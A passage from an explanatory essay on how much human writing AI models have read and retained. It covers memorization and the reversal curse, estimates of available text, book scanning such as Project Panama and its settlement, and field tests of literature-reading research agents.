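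A model could avoid such errors by declining to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of primitive circuits that track what Claude knows, and the probes for true statements provide similar evidence, so models may have some of the information they need to do this. An error rate on rare facts is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on how readily a model declines as well as on how much it has stored. A model that refused every doubtful question would make few mistakes but wouldn't be much help with local history.

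### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also store a fact that it can use in only one direction. If it learns from the sentence "Ada Pell is the mother of the organist John Pell", it may correctly name Ada's son but be unable to name John's mother. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "A is B" doesn't always imply "B is A", so the usual summary that models trained on the first fail to learn the second can mislead. For example, "Ada is a mother" doesn't mean that any mother is Ada. A fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of".

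*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in a controlled setting that models do grasp such inverses, and that the trouble came from word order. When a model learns to predict the next token, a sentence that names Ada before John trains it to get from Ada to John, but not from John to Ada. When the training text gave facts in both orders, models did almost equally well in both directions. Models that don't generate text strictly from left to right also have less trouble.

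The reversal curse is now better understood and partly avoidable, but it still affects left-to-right models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes one remedy. The curse does little harm to knowledge of famous people, because writers state facts about them in both directions. It matters most for facts stated only once, which a model is also least likely to have stored at all.

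### Books that models can recite

Models can't store the whole library word for word, but they do store some books that way. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books, partly because both sides in copyright lawsuits were making sweeping claims about what models keep. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, and counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. That threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token an 87% chance would barely reach it. In a novel published after the models' training, no distinctive passage came close to the threshold.

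Most models had memorized very little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost completely, and could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter* from its first few words. With a stricter threshold of 1%, the researchers could recover 91% of *Harry Potter* piece by piece, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel that was also in the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found similarly uneven results for four commercial chatbots, recovering 10% or less in most experiments but almost the entire text of a few books.

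At 2 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 350,000 average books word for word if it held nothing else. That is nearly twice as many as in the collection the researchers sampled from, so storage capacity alone doesn't explain the difference between the two novels. Repetition is a more likely explanation, because people quote and copy *Harry Potter* all over the internet. Cooper and colleagues suspected this when they chose popular books for their sample, but they didn't measure how often each text appeared in training.

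Training probably adds to the bias that Russell saw in books, since a model keeps the most of whatever people have copied most often.

### Studying a text instead of reading it once

If repeating facts in different words helps a model retain them, developers can add that repetition to the training data. For example, they can have a language model paraphrase each document or turn it into questions and answers, then train on the results. In "active reading", the model devises its own ways of studying a document and writes the study material itself.

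*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compared these methods. Generating more paraphrases and question-and-answer pairs helped at first, but the gains leveled off. With active reading, the model's answers kept improving up to 4 billion generated words. Recall of any particular fact still fell as the number of documents grew. The researchers thought the low learning rates usual in this kind of additional training kept the model from using enough of its capacity for new facts, so they also tried a much higher rate with ordinary pretraining text mixed in.

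Learning a whole library this way would take a great deal of compute. Restating every book 100 times would turn 15 trillion tokens into 1,500 trillion, and in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments 100 exposures produced only half of the full storage rate. Restating the books also wouldn't increase how much the parameters can hold. The method makes more sense for a hospital's guidelines or a company's manuals, where someone has already decided what is worth knowing.

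### What retrieval can replace

A machine pretrained on every book therefore retains the famous parts well but much of the rest hardly at all. In his forecast, Russell treats reading as a way of getting information, but pretraining is a poor way to get a fact that only one book mentions.

Storing the books themselves is easy by comparison. Fully compressed, the library is 60 trillion bits, or 7.5 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. With retrieval, word order causes much less trouble because the model has the whole sentence in its context. For a clear question whose answer is written in one place, retrieval makes up for most of what pretraining loses, provided the search finds the page.

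Retrieval helps less when the answer depends on a whole book or on hundreds of documents, as the reading tests showed. It also depends on knowing what to look for. Suppose the parish history records that the bridge fell in the spring of 1874, and the ledger of a foundry forty miles away records a bad batch of iron the winter before. A search for the bridge will find the history. Nobody would search for the ledger without already suspecting the iron, and that suspicion has to come from what the model learned in training.

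Russell's hope for a cancer cure is an example of this. If the evidence is spread over papers that don't cite one another or use the same terms, a search for one won't bring up the others. A model that has learned general biology well might predict which papers are related, then retrieve them to check the details. That prediction would have to come from pretraining, which is better at capturing general patterns shared by many papers than an odd result that appears in only one.

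## How much writing exists and how much machines have read

A machine can't train on the foundry's ledger or retrieve it while the only copy is in a box in someone's attic. Before machines can read everything, as Russell forecast, someone has to digitize the writing and AI developers have to obtain it.

### The stock of public text

In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI calculate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of human-written public text good enough for training, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is 20 times the 15 trillion tokens in Russell's 150 million books.

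They started from the number of pages in Google's search index, which they estimated by searching for 100 words whose frequency on the web they already knew. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index contains about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

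250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave a somewhat higher median of 510 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues then reduced this figure because much of the web is junk. They judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could use only 10% to 40% of the text without making their models much worse. But a model can also learn from training on the same text several times, so they multiplied what was left by up to five.

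The 300 trillion therefore includes repeat readings. Taking 10% to 40% of 510 trillion gives about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct usable text. This range is better for Russell's forecast, because rereading a page doesn't bring a machine closer to having read everything.

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of computing power and estimated an 80% chance that models would use the full stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers often train small models on more text than is most efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. If they did this moderately, the stock would run out by 2027, and in an extreme case by 2025.

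In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They have since moved the date, partly because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than curated collections such as books and papers. Russell's remark that developers had "used up" the high-quality text fits the older definition of quality better than the newer one. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the field, repeats the newer range, according to Data Stewards.

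### What developers have disclosed

Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025. According to Willison, Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, released in July 2026, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. If the largest training sets had kept growing 2.4-fold a year after Llama 3, they would have passed 100 trillion tokens by then. Disclosed training sets have grown more slowly, but the companies with the strongest models don't publish the size of theirs.

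A token count also doesn't measure how much distinct writing a model has read. FineWeb, a widely used public training set of filtered English web pages, has 15 trillion tokens. The blog Educating Silicon (2024) says that removing all repetition would leave only 3 to 4 trillion. FineWeb's makers kept the repeated pages on purpose because models trained without them did worse. So a model can process as many tokens as all the world's books contain without reading most of those books, or even most of the web.

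### How many books there are and who has scanned them

The figure of 15 trillion tokens for all books may be too low. Educating Silicon includes self-published titles, assumes 180 million books of 90,000 words each, and gets 21 trillion. The Open Source Initiative's *A new paradigm for publishing library collections* reports that Harvard's Institutional Books collection has 1.04 million scanned volumes containing 248 billion tokens. That is about 238,000 tokens per volume, more than twice the assumed average. At that length, 150 million books would contain about 36 trillion tokens. But the Harvard volumes are mostly nineteenth- and twentieth-century books from a university library, which are probably longer than average, and scanning errors and foreign languages tend to raise the token count. Even 36 trillion tokens is only about 7% of the text on the indexed web.

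Google said in 2019 that it had scanned 40 million books, a little over a quarter of Russell's total. Shadow libraries, online collections of pirated books and papers, hold about 31 million books. Some books are surely in both, though nobody seems to know how many.

For years, training sets included far fewer books than this. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, write that the first GPT and BERT both trained on BookCorpus, which held 7,000 novels and leaned toward romance and fantasy. By 2023, Meta's original LLaMA had trained on about 170,000 books, still only about one book in 900. A third of them were fiction.

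### Project Panama

In early 2024, Anthropic stepped up a secret plan to get many more books. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of the Washington Post's report on a planning document that had just become public in a court case. The document describes the plan, Project Panama, as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and says the company did not want the work to be known.

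Destructive scanning means cutting off a book's spine so that a machine can scan the loose pages quickly. Literary Hub reports that the filings describe a hydraulic cutter, high-speed scanners and a recycling company that collected the remains. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars and cut up millions of books, according to the Post text quoted in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up's plan to scan and dispose of millions*.

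Like Russell, Anthropic wanted to cover every book, but at least part of its purpose was different. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the company wanted the books to teach its model "how to write well". A model might learn that from a few million good books without retaining much of their content.

The project was also far from scanning all the world's books. Huxiu's *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), a Chinese article narrated by a book due to be destroyed and so not the most reliable source, puts the scanning capacity at 500,000 to 2 million books in six months. At that rate, 150 million books would take between 38 and 150 years. Publishers and self-publishing authors release up to 4 million new titles a year, so even the faster rate would only just keep up with new books. More money and more scanners could shorten this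 a great deal, as long as copies of the books are for sale.

Huxiu also reports that every scan went into a permanent research library but that Anthropic selected only a small share of the scans for training. If so, the number of books a company has scanned is a poor measure of how many its models have read.

### The ruling and the settlement

The documents became public because the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Besides buying books, the company had downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization.

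In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025) for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, which is copying that US copyright law allows without permission, because it was "exceedingly transformative". He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic had only replaced each paper copy with a digital one and had not passed the scans on. But he held that the company had no right to stock its library with pirated copies.

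The ruling on scanning gives companies a reason to destroy the books. Because the paper copies no longer existed, Anthropic could argue that it had replaced them with scans. A company that kept both might find that harder to argue. But this was one trial judge's decision, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. It is more accurate to say that Anthropic paid about $3,000 per book for acquiring and keeping pirated copies than for training on them, because Alsup had ruled that the training itself was lawful. The Associated Press (2026) describes the payment as compensation for the training.

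The settlement covers 482,460 works, and authors and publishers had filed claims for 91.3% of them, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The number of works covered is about 7% of the number of pirated files. Many files were duplicates or didn't meet the settlement's conditions, such as registration with the US Copyright Office, so the number of works covered doesn't show how many different books Anthropic had.

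### Buying up old books

In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, which runs a book database, was offering to find printed books in bulk for AI developers. ISBNdb advertised that books printed before 2022 could not contain text written by chatbots. It promised to keep buyers' names secret because "AI company destroys two million books" would make a bad headline, according to text from its site quoted in Slashdot's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*. ISBNdb took the offer down nine days after the report. According to 404 Media, it said that it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that the page had been "a test of market interest".

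ISBNdb's page is therefore weak evidence that anyone was buying. Better evidence came in August. A bookseller who had received an anonymous order for about 1,000 books agreed to hide a tracking device in one of them, and 404 Media followed it to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas (*We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*). Workers there said they cut the bindings off books and scanned the pages. Amazon replied that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book* points out that this statement doesn't mention AI.

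One worker gave a fuller account in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The shipments included sealed Japanese books, German and Russian books, stock from the University of London and papers presented to the British Parliament. Other staff scanned the barcodes to remove duplicates. The worker counted 20 to 25 scanners and had first heard that the books were for Kindles.

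Other buyers are harder to identify. A Singapore-based company called 2077AI sent the Dutch antiquarian bookseller Pieter de Vries a list of 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and asked him to estimate the cost of shipping them to China. De Vries thought the request was spam (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*).

The strongest objection is that these companies may be destroying books that are hard to replace. The Amazon worker had seen books that looked rare and complained that the company was "reducing the amount of available copies for other people". TechRadar's *A cultural crime against humanity?* describes the destruction of ultra-rare books. Anthropic told Sataua that none of its programs acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books.

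The harm this does depends on how many copies survive. Readers would barely miss one copy of a 2021 business textbook, but pulping one of the last five copies of a local history is a real loss, especially if the scan stays in a private library that only the company can search. The available evidence suggests that the pulped books are mostly common ones. In the tracking report, quoted by FlowingData, one bookseller noticed that the big orders never included very rare books without ISBNs, the numbers behind the barcodes, and suspected that companies were working through the list of ISBNs.

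If that is right, it also limits what machines will read. Publishers began using ISBNs only around 1970, so a buyer who works from the list will miss older books unless someone has reprinted them. The parish history of 1890 would not be cut up for scanning, and machines would not read its account of when the bridge fell down.

### Writing outside the web and the bookshops

Much of what people have written is neither on the open web nor for sale. The table gives estimates where they exist, but most could be several times too high or too low. The estimate for academic articles comes from Educating Silicon and from Mulvany (2025), who started from publishers' own records in *how much content is there in the publisher ecosystem*.

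| Kind of text | Trillions of tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Academic articles | 1 to 1.5 | Educating Silicon; Mulvany |
| US federal court documents | 2.7 | Educating Silicon |
| Facebook | 100 to 140 | Villalobos and colleagues; Educating Silicon |
| Indexed web, for comparison | 510 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Stored instant messages | 650 to over 1,000 | Educating Silicon; Villalobos and colleagues |
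| Stored email | 1,200 | Educating Silicon |

The size of a body of text is a poor guide to its value. All the academic articles ever published come to less than 0.3% of the indexed web, but Russell's cure for cancer is much more likely to be in them than in the rest. The obstacle is access, since many of the articles are behind paywalls. Anyone can download US federal court documents, but at ten cents a page, the full set would cost about a billion dollars.

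Websites also disappear or restrict access by machines. Studies have found that between 2% and 16% of web links stop working each year. At those rates, between 18% and 83% would break over ten years, though some of the pages will have moved to a new address. Some site owners ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. According to the programming blog youngju.dev (2026), Common Crawl, the public archive used in many training sets, follows these requests, so those sites don't appear in it at all. Developers with their own crawlers or paid licenses may have some of these pages.

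Languages other than English are harder to count. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, but the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet puts the English share of the web at only about 20%. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that if the lower figure is right, the web could be 2.25 times as large as they estimated. Most of the additional text would be in languages that crawlers and search engines miss. Neither figure covers languages whose speakers have put little online, and the main source of text in those languages may be printed books and local archives.

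Private messages and email are the largest category by far. Villalobos and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because using them would seriously violate people's privacy and because they are split among rival companies. Company records are also mostly private, and nobody seems to have measured how much text they contain. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* estimates that developers have used less than 0.01% of the world's data. Its total of 180 zettabytes includes data other than text, so the percentage doesn't measure the share of human writing that developers have used.

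Machines do read some of this private text, by retrieving it from a company's own files. A developer's models could read an enormous amount this way across many customers. But each customer's files are normally available only in that customer's sessions, so no single reader combines them as Russell's machine would.

### Handwriting and archives

None of these estimates includes the handwritten letters, registers and account books in the world's archives. Until recently, a machine could have done little with them even if someone had photographed every page.

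RISE, a set of tests run at the University of Basel, scores current models on historical documents out of 100. The best model scores 99.1 on book pages printed in Fraktur, an old German typeface. On fifteenth-century German manuscripts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the best score, 88.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 87.1. If every lost point were a wrong letter and the errors were spread evenly, a score of 88.4 would mean a mistake in nearly half of all five-letter words. The real text is probably more readable than that, because errors tend to cluster and models can also lose points for changing the old spelling or mixing margin notes into the main text.

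Scores also depend on the task. Models do very well on typed and handwritten index cards from the 1940s (96.9), but the best score for extracting names, dates and places from twentieth-century Swiss business letters is 89, and several recent models score below 60. A machine that reads a million letters and stores the results will also store its mistakes, although a historian can check a doubtful name against the original page.

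For most archives, though, the slow part is the earlier work of opening the boxes and photographing the pages, often by hand and without cutting anything.

### Text that machines wrote

Russell spoke of everything people have written, but it is getting harder to tell which text people wrote. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion words a day. *Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) quotes a December 2025 estimate that one AI company might generate 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the company would generate as much text as Russell's whole library in a day and a half. People write about 1.5 trillion tokens a day in messages and email combined, according to Educating Silicon's figures.

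Most machine-written text goes to one user and never reaches the web, but enough does to complicate counts of human writing. A page from 2026 may have been written by a person, a machine or both, and crawling software can't reliably identify which. Villalobos and colleagues excluded AI-generated text from the part of their estimate based on internet users, but later counts of web pages will include it unless someone finds a way to filter it out.

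Developers also put machine-written text into training sets on purpose. Anthropic told Sataua that it trains its models partly on data it generates itself. A training set could double in size this way without adding any human writing. This can be useful, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. But models trained repeatedly on their own output can drift away from what people write and become more uniform, which is why developers value text from before 2022.

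### What share machines have read

How much writing exists, and what share of it machines have read, depends mostly on what counts as writing. Educating Silicon and Villalobos et al. both estimate that all stored text, including private messages, comes to roughly 2,000 to 3,000 trillion tokens. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens would be about 2% of that, but the true share is lower because they include images, audio and video.

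Anthropic's collection is the clearest evidence for books. Its seven million pirated files would be just under 5% of 150 million books, even with no duplicates. The books it purchased might double that share. Google could have covered a much larger share if it trained its models on everything it had scanned, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

Machines have read a larger share of good public web text, though the size of that share is very uncertain. If all of Inkling's 45 trillion tokens were distinct human writing, they would make up 23% to 90% of the 50 to 200 trillion tokens available. If three-quarters were repeats, as in FineWeb, the share would be 6% to 23%. Both ranges are too high, because they count Inkling's image, audio and video tokens as text.

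Machines have not read everything by any of these counts, and they will probably never read all private text. They could read nearly all good public web pages within a few years, and nearly all books if companies keep buying and scanning them.

To narrow these ranges, developers would have to publish how many distinct tokens their models trained on, how many of those came from people, and which books and languages they included. Outsiders now mostly learn such things by accident, as when a lawsuit revealed Project Panama and a tracking device in a parcel revealed Amazon's warehouse. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may have trained on far more than 45 trillion tokens, or on less text of higher quality, and outsiders can't tell which from the published figures.

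## Field studies of systems that read the research literature

In Russell's most hopeful example of machine reading, biologists already have the evidence for a cancer cure but haven't put it together, and a machine could find the cure by reading their papers. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called such overlooked evidence "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes it as published knowledge that stays buried because researchers in one field are unaware of those in another. Swanson was interested in pairs of literatures that bear on each other but have no articles in common.

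### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress makes the small arteries of the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white. Swanson, who was not a physician, worked largely from article titles. According to *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, a search for Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Swanson then searched the literature on these properties of blood for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's. Some of those articles showed that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds that platelets clump more than usual in Raynaud's patients and that a fatty acid in fish oil reduces this clumping.

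The argument has the form A–B–C. Fish oil (A) thins the blood (B), and thick blood (B) is associated with Raynaud's (C), so fish oil might relieve Raynaud's. Both premises had been published, but apparently nobody had drawn the conclusion. The conclusion was only a hypothesis, because thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them.

In 1989, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah reported a double-blind trial with 32 patients. Among those with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, 5 of 11 who took fish oil no longer had attacks when exposed to cold, compared with 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Chance could explain that difference in such small groups, though the fish oil group as a whole also took longer to have an attack. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. Swanson therefore seems to have been partly right, though the treatment is modest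 and the condition is usually mild.

He found several more connections, including one between magnesium and migraine, and researchers began writing programs to find such connections automatically. The programs soon produced far too many candidates. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared intermediate terms with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when ranked by the number of shared terms and 1,512th when ranked by a statistical measure of how strongly terms are associated. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th by the same two measures.

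*Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* did better using only records from before 1986. It trained a classifier to discard irrelevant linking concepts, which cut them from 1,852 to 323 and moved fish oil from 128th to 105th. Also keeping only concepts of certain broad types left 47 and raised fish oil to 45th. A laboratory working down that list would still have had to test 44 other candidates before fish oil. Some of those might also have worked, but the ranking can't show which. Swanson's discoveries had also become the field's standard test, so developers could keep adjusting a method until it found fish oil without making it any better at finding something new.

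These programs mostly counted how often terms occurred together. A language model can also identify how the terms in a sentence are related, such as whether fish oil raises or lowers viscosity, so it should be able to discard many of the false links.

### Agents that search for an answer

PaperQA2, built by FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, was one of the first agents to be compared carefully with scientists. It turns a question into a keyword search, splits the papers it finds into passages and ranks them. A language model then summarizes each of the best passages as it relates to the question and scores its relevance, and the agent writes an answer from the summaries. If it has found too little, it can search again or follow citations from one paper to another.

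Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, tested a language agent on 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings that appeared in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were working toward a PhD in biology or a related science answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week and could use their institutions' journal subscriptions, and they were paid $3 to $12 per question as an incentive to answer correctly.

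PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the scientists. Over all questions, including those declined, it got 66.0% right and they got 67.7%. It declined about 22% of the questions, and the scientists' figures imply that they declined about 8%. The agent didn't find more of the answers than the scientists did, so its "superhuman" result reflects an ability to recognize when not to answer, which is useful in a research assistant.

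A second test is closer to Russell's hope, because it compares one paper with the rest of the literature. Skarlinski and colleagues had a version of the agent extract about 35 claims from each of 93 randomly chosen biology papers and look for published evidence against them. For instance, one 2010 paper linked a protein called LEF1 to longer survival in colorectal cancer, and a 2011 study linked it to shorter survival. The agent reported 2.34 contradictions per paper on average. Experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample, which leaves about 1.6 per paper.

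Skarlinski and colleagues worried that the agent's reasoning had swayed the experts, so they gave experts the same passages without the reasoning. These experts agreed with the agent on only about 60% of claims, but with one another on about 75%. Because the question was yes-or-no, 60% is not much better than a coin flip. The agent seems to have been overconfident, and a scientist following up its contradictions would have wasted a lot of time. Even a real contradiction doesn't show which paper is wrong, or whether both are right about different patients.

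OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, answers broader questions by searching 45 million open-access papers. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, compared its answers with experts' answers. Other experts preferred OpenScholar's answers 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o as its language model and 51% when it used a much smaller one. GPT-4o without the search system won only 32% of such comparisons, and 78% to 90% of its citations were to papers that don't exist. These preferences don't measure how often the answers were wrong, and longer answers that cover more ground tend to win such comparisons.

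Both systems are from 2024 and use language models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are probably higher than a similar agent's would be today. The test with the experts and the contradictions is still one of the few that measured how often a system is wrong when it compares a paper with the rest of its field.

### Automated systematic reviews

In medicine, a systematic review tries to find every study on a question, judges how reliable each one is and combines their results. It often takes more than a year, much of it spent screening thousands of search results, most of which are irrelevant.

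In *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a system called otto-SR to screen 32,357 search results from five systematic reviews. It kept 96.7% of the relevant studies (its sensitivity) and rejected 97.9% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). Graduate-level researchers kept 81.7% of the relevant studies and rejected 98.1% of the irrelevant ones.

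Suppose a search returns 10,000 articles, of which 100 belong in the review. At these rates, otto-SR would miss about 3 of them and the researchers about 18, while each would wrongly keep around 200 others. The difference in missed articles matters because nobody goes back for an article that a screener has rejected, whereas someone will notice an irrelevant one at the next step.

Otto-SR also extracted data from the studies more accurately than people did, getting 93.1% of the data points right compared with their 79.7%. For randomized trials, its judgments of how far bias might have distorted a study agreed almost perfectly with the reference (0.98, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was lower for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

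Cao and colleagues then had the system redo all 12 reviews from one issue of the Cochrane Library, the best-known collection of systematic reviews. Using a whole issue kept them from choosing only reviews on which the system did well. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Some of the additional studies may have come out after the original reviews, but an earlier version of the abstract reported a median of two studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. With the larger set of studies, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significant result.

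This is the best evidence so far that machines can find published knowledge that experts have overlooked, and that such knowledge can change a medical conclusion. But two human reviewers checked the discrepancies and verified the data behind the new results. The earlier abstract claimed "superhuman performance" and said the system had done about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days, while the revised one says the system performs well. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* notes that the system had not been publicly released as of 2026, so other groups can't easily repeat the test.

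A systematic review also starts with a question someone has already asked, such as whether a certain drug lowers blood pressure, whereas Swanson had to come up with the question about fish oil himself.

### Predicting results

To choose such questions well, a reader needs some sense of how an experiment is likely to turn out. BrainBench, which Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, tests this ability in neuroscience. The test-taker sees two versions of a recent paper's abstract, the original and a coherent version with an altered result, and has to pick the original. Language models were right 81.4% of the time on average, and 171 neuroscientists were right 63.4% of the time. Counting only the fifth of human answers that came from people with the most expertise in the topic raised the human score to only 66.2%.

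Luo and colleagues scored each version of an abstract with the same kind of penalty for improbable words used in pretraining, and took the version with the lower penalty as the model's answer. The models didn't write out any reasoning. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well.

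In follow-up work, members of the same group trained a small model with 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience literature, less than a ten-thousandth of the text in Russell's library. It roughly matched the experts. Models trained on the same literature with the text reversed did about as well, which suggests that the way these models learn from the literature is quite unlike the way a neuroscientist reads it.

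BrainBench supports part of Russell's argument, since a machine that has read a field can pick up regularities in it that experts miss. The test resembles forecasting world events, except that someone already knows the outcome. But scientists rarely choose between two finished results, one of which is certain to be true. A system that picks correctly four times out of five in that setting might still have been little help in the fish oil case, which had over a thousand candidates, most of them presumably wrong.

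### From reading to new findings

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, goes further by combining reading with data analysis. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours, running many copies of one agent that analyzes data and another that searches the literature. After each cycle, it adds summaries of their findings to a shared store, which it uses to plan the next cycle. A typical run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. The shared store is an attempt to pool knowledge better than Russell's experts can, since they have separate brains and can share what they know only in meetings.

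Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists check each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The scientists judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. This included 85.5% of those based on data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and 57.9% of syntheses, which interpret data and literature together.

The percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were syntheses and that 11 of these held up, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, the result is discouraging for Russell's idea, because the system was least reliable at synthesis and the cancer cure would be a synthesis.

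Mitchener and colleagues also estimate that a Kosmos run does the equivalent of 4.1 months of expert work. They allow 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis, and reading accounts for more than half the total. A scientist might well have skipped most of those 1,500 papers. Seven academic groups gave a higher estimate, about six months, but they were judging a system they were collaborating with.

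The paper presents seven discoveries, three of which reproduce findings that Kosmos had not seen. For one of those three, Kosmos analyzed brain chemistry data from cooled mice and concluded, as the original researchers had, that the cold brain saves energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It also tried to rule out another explanation, but the data were not adequate for that.

Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses but doesn't run experiments, produced a similar case in early 2025. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Its top suggestion, that they take tails from many different viruses, matched his team's unpublished finding, which had taken years of work. But the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same team that showed this DNA taking viral tails. Penadés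 told *New Scientist* that all the pieces of the answer were already in print in different places and that the system had put them together.

That is very close to what Russell and Swanson had in mind, but a scientist who already knew the answer had framed the question. Swanson's discovery was difficult largely because no one had told him to consider fish oil.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved the problems. Bloom's site had listed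 them as open only because he didn't know of the solutions.

The embarrassment obscured a real achievement. Problem 339, for example, asks about sums of distinct whole numbers from certain sets. Three mathematicians answered it in a 2003 paper, but more than twenty years later the person who kept the list still didn't know. Searching for an Erdős problem's wording often fails because a paper may solve the problem in different notation or as a side result. A model that recognizes the same question in another form does something that earlier search engines could not.

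The episode partly supports Russell's suggestion. It shows that answers can be in print for decades without reaching the people who want them. But each of these answers was complete in one place, so the model didn't have to combine anything.

The episode also shows why finding an old proof is easy to confuse with discovering a new one. Anyone can confirm that a proof is old by opening the paper it appears in, but confirming that it is new requires searching the literature and finding nothing. That conclusion is only as reliable as the search. In the post, Weil treated Bloom's list as if it were such a search.

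The proofs of major open problems in 2026 were not retrieved from existing text. One example is OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of the theory behind the strong nuclear force. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, and OpenAI had not released it at the time. Mathematicians will need it to see how much of the argument rearranges known ideas. Even if much of it does, searching could not have produced the result, because nobody had written it down.

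Machines can now go beyond what people have written, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check an argument from start to finish. But a hypothesis about cancer has to be tested in cells, then animals, then people, and more reasoning by a model can't show whether it is right.

### Whole research projects

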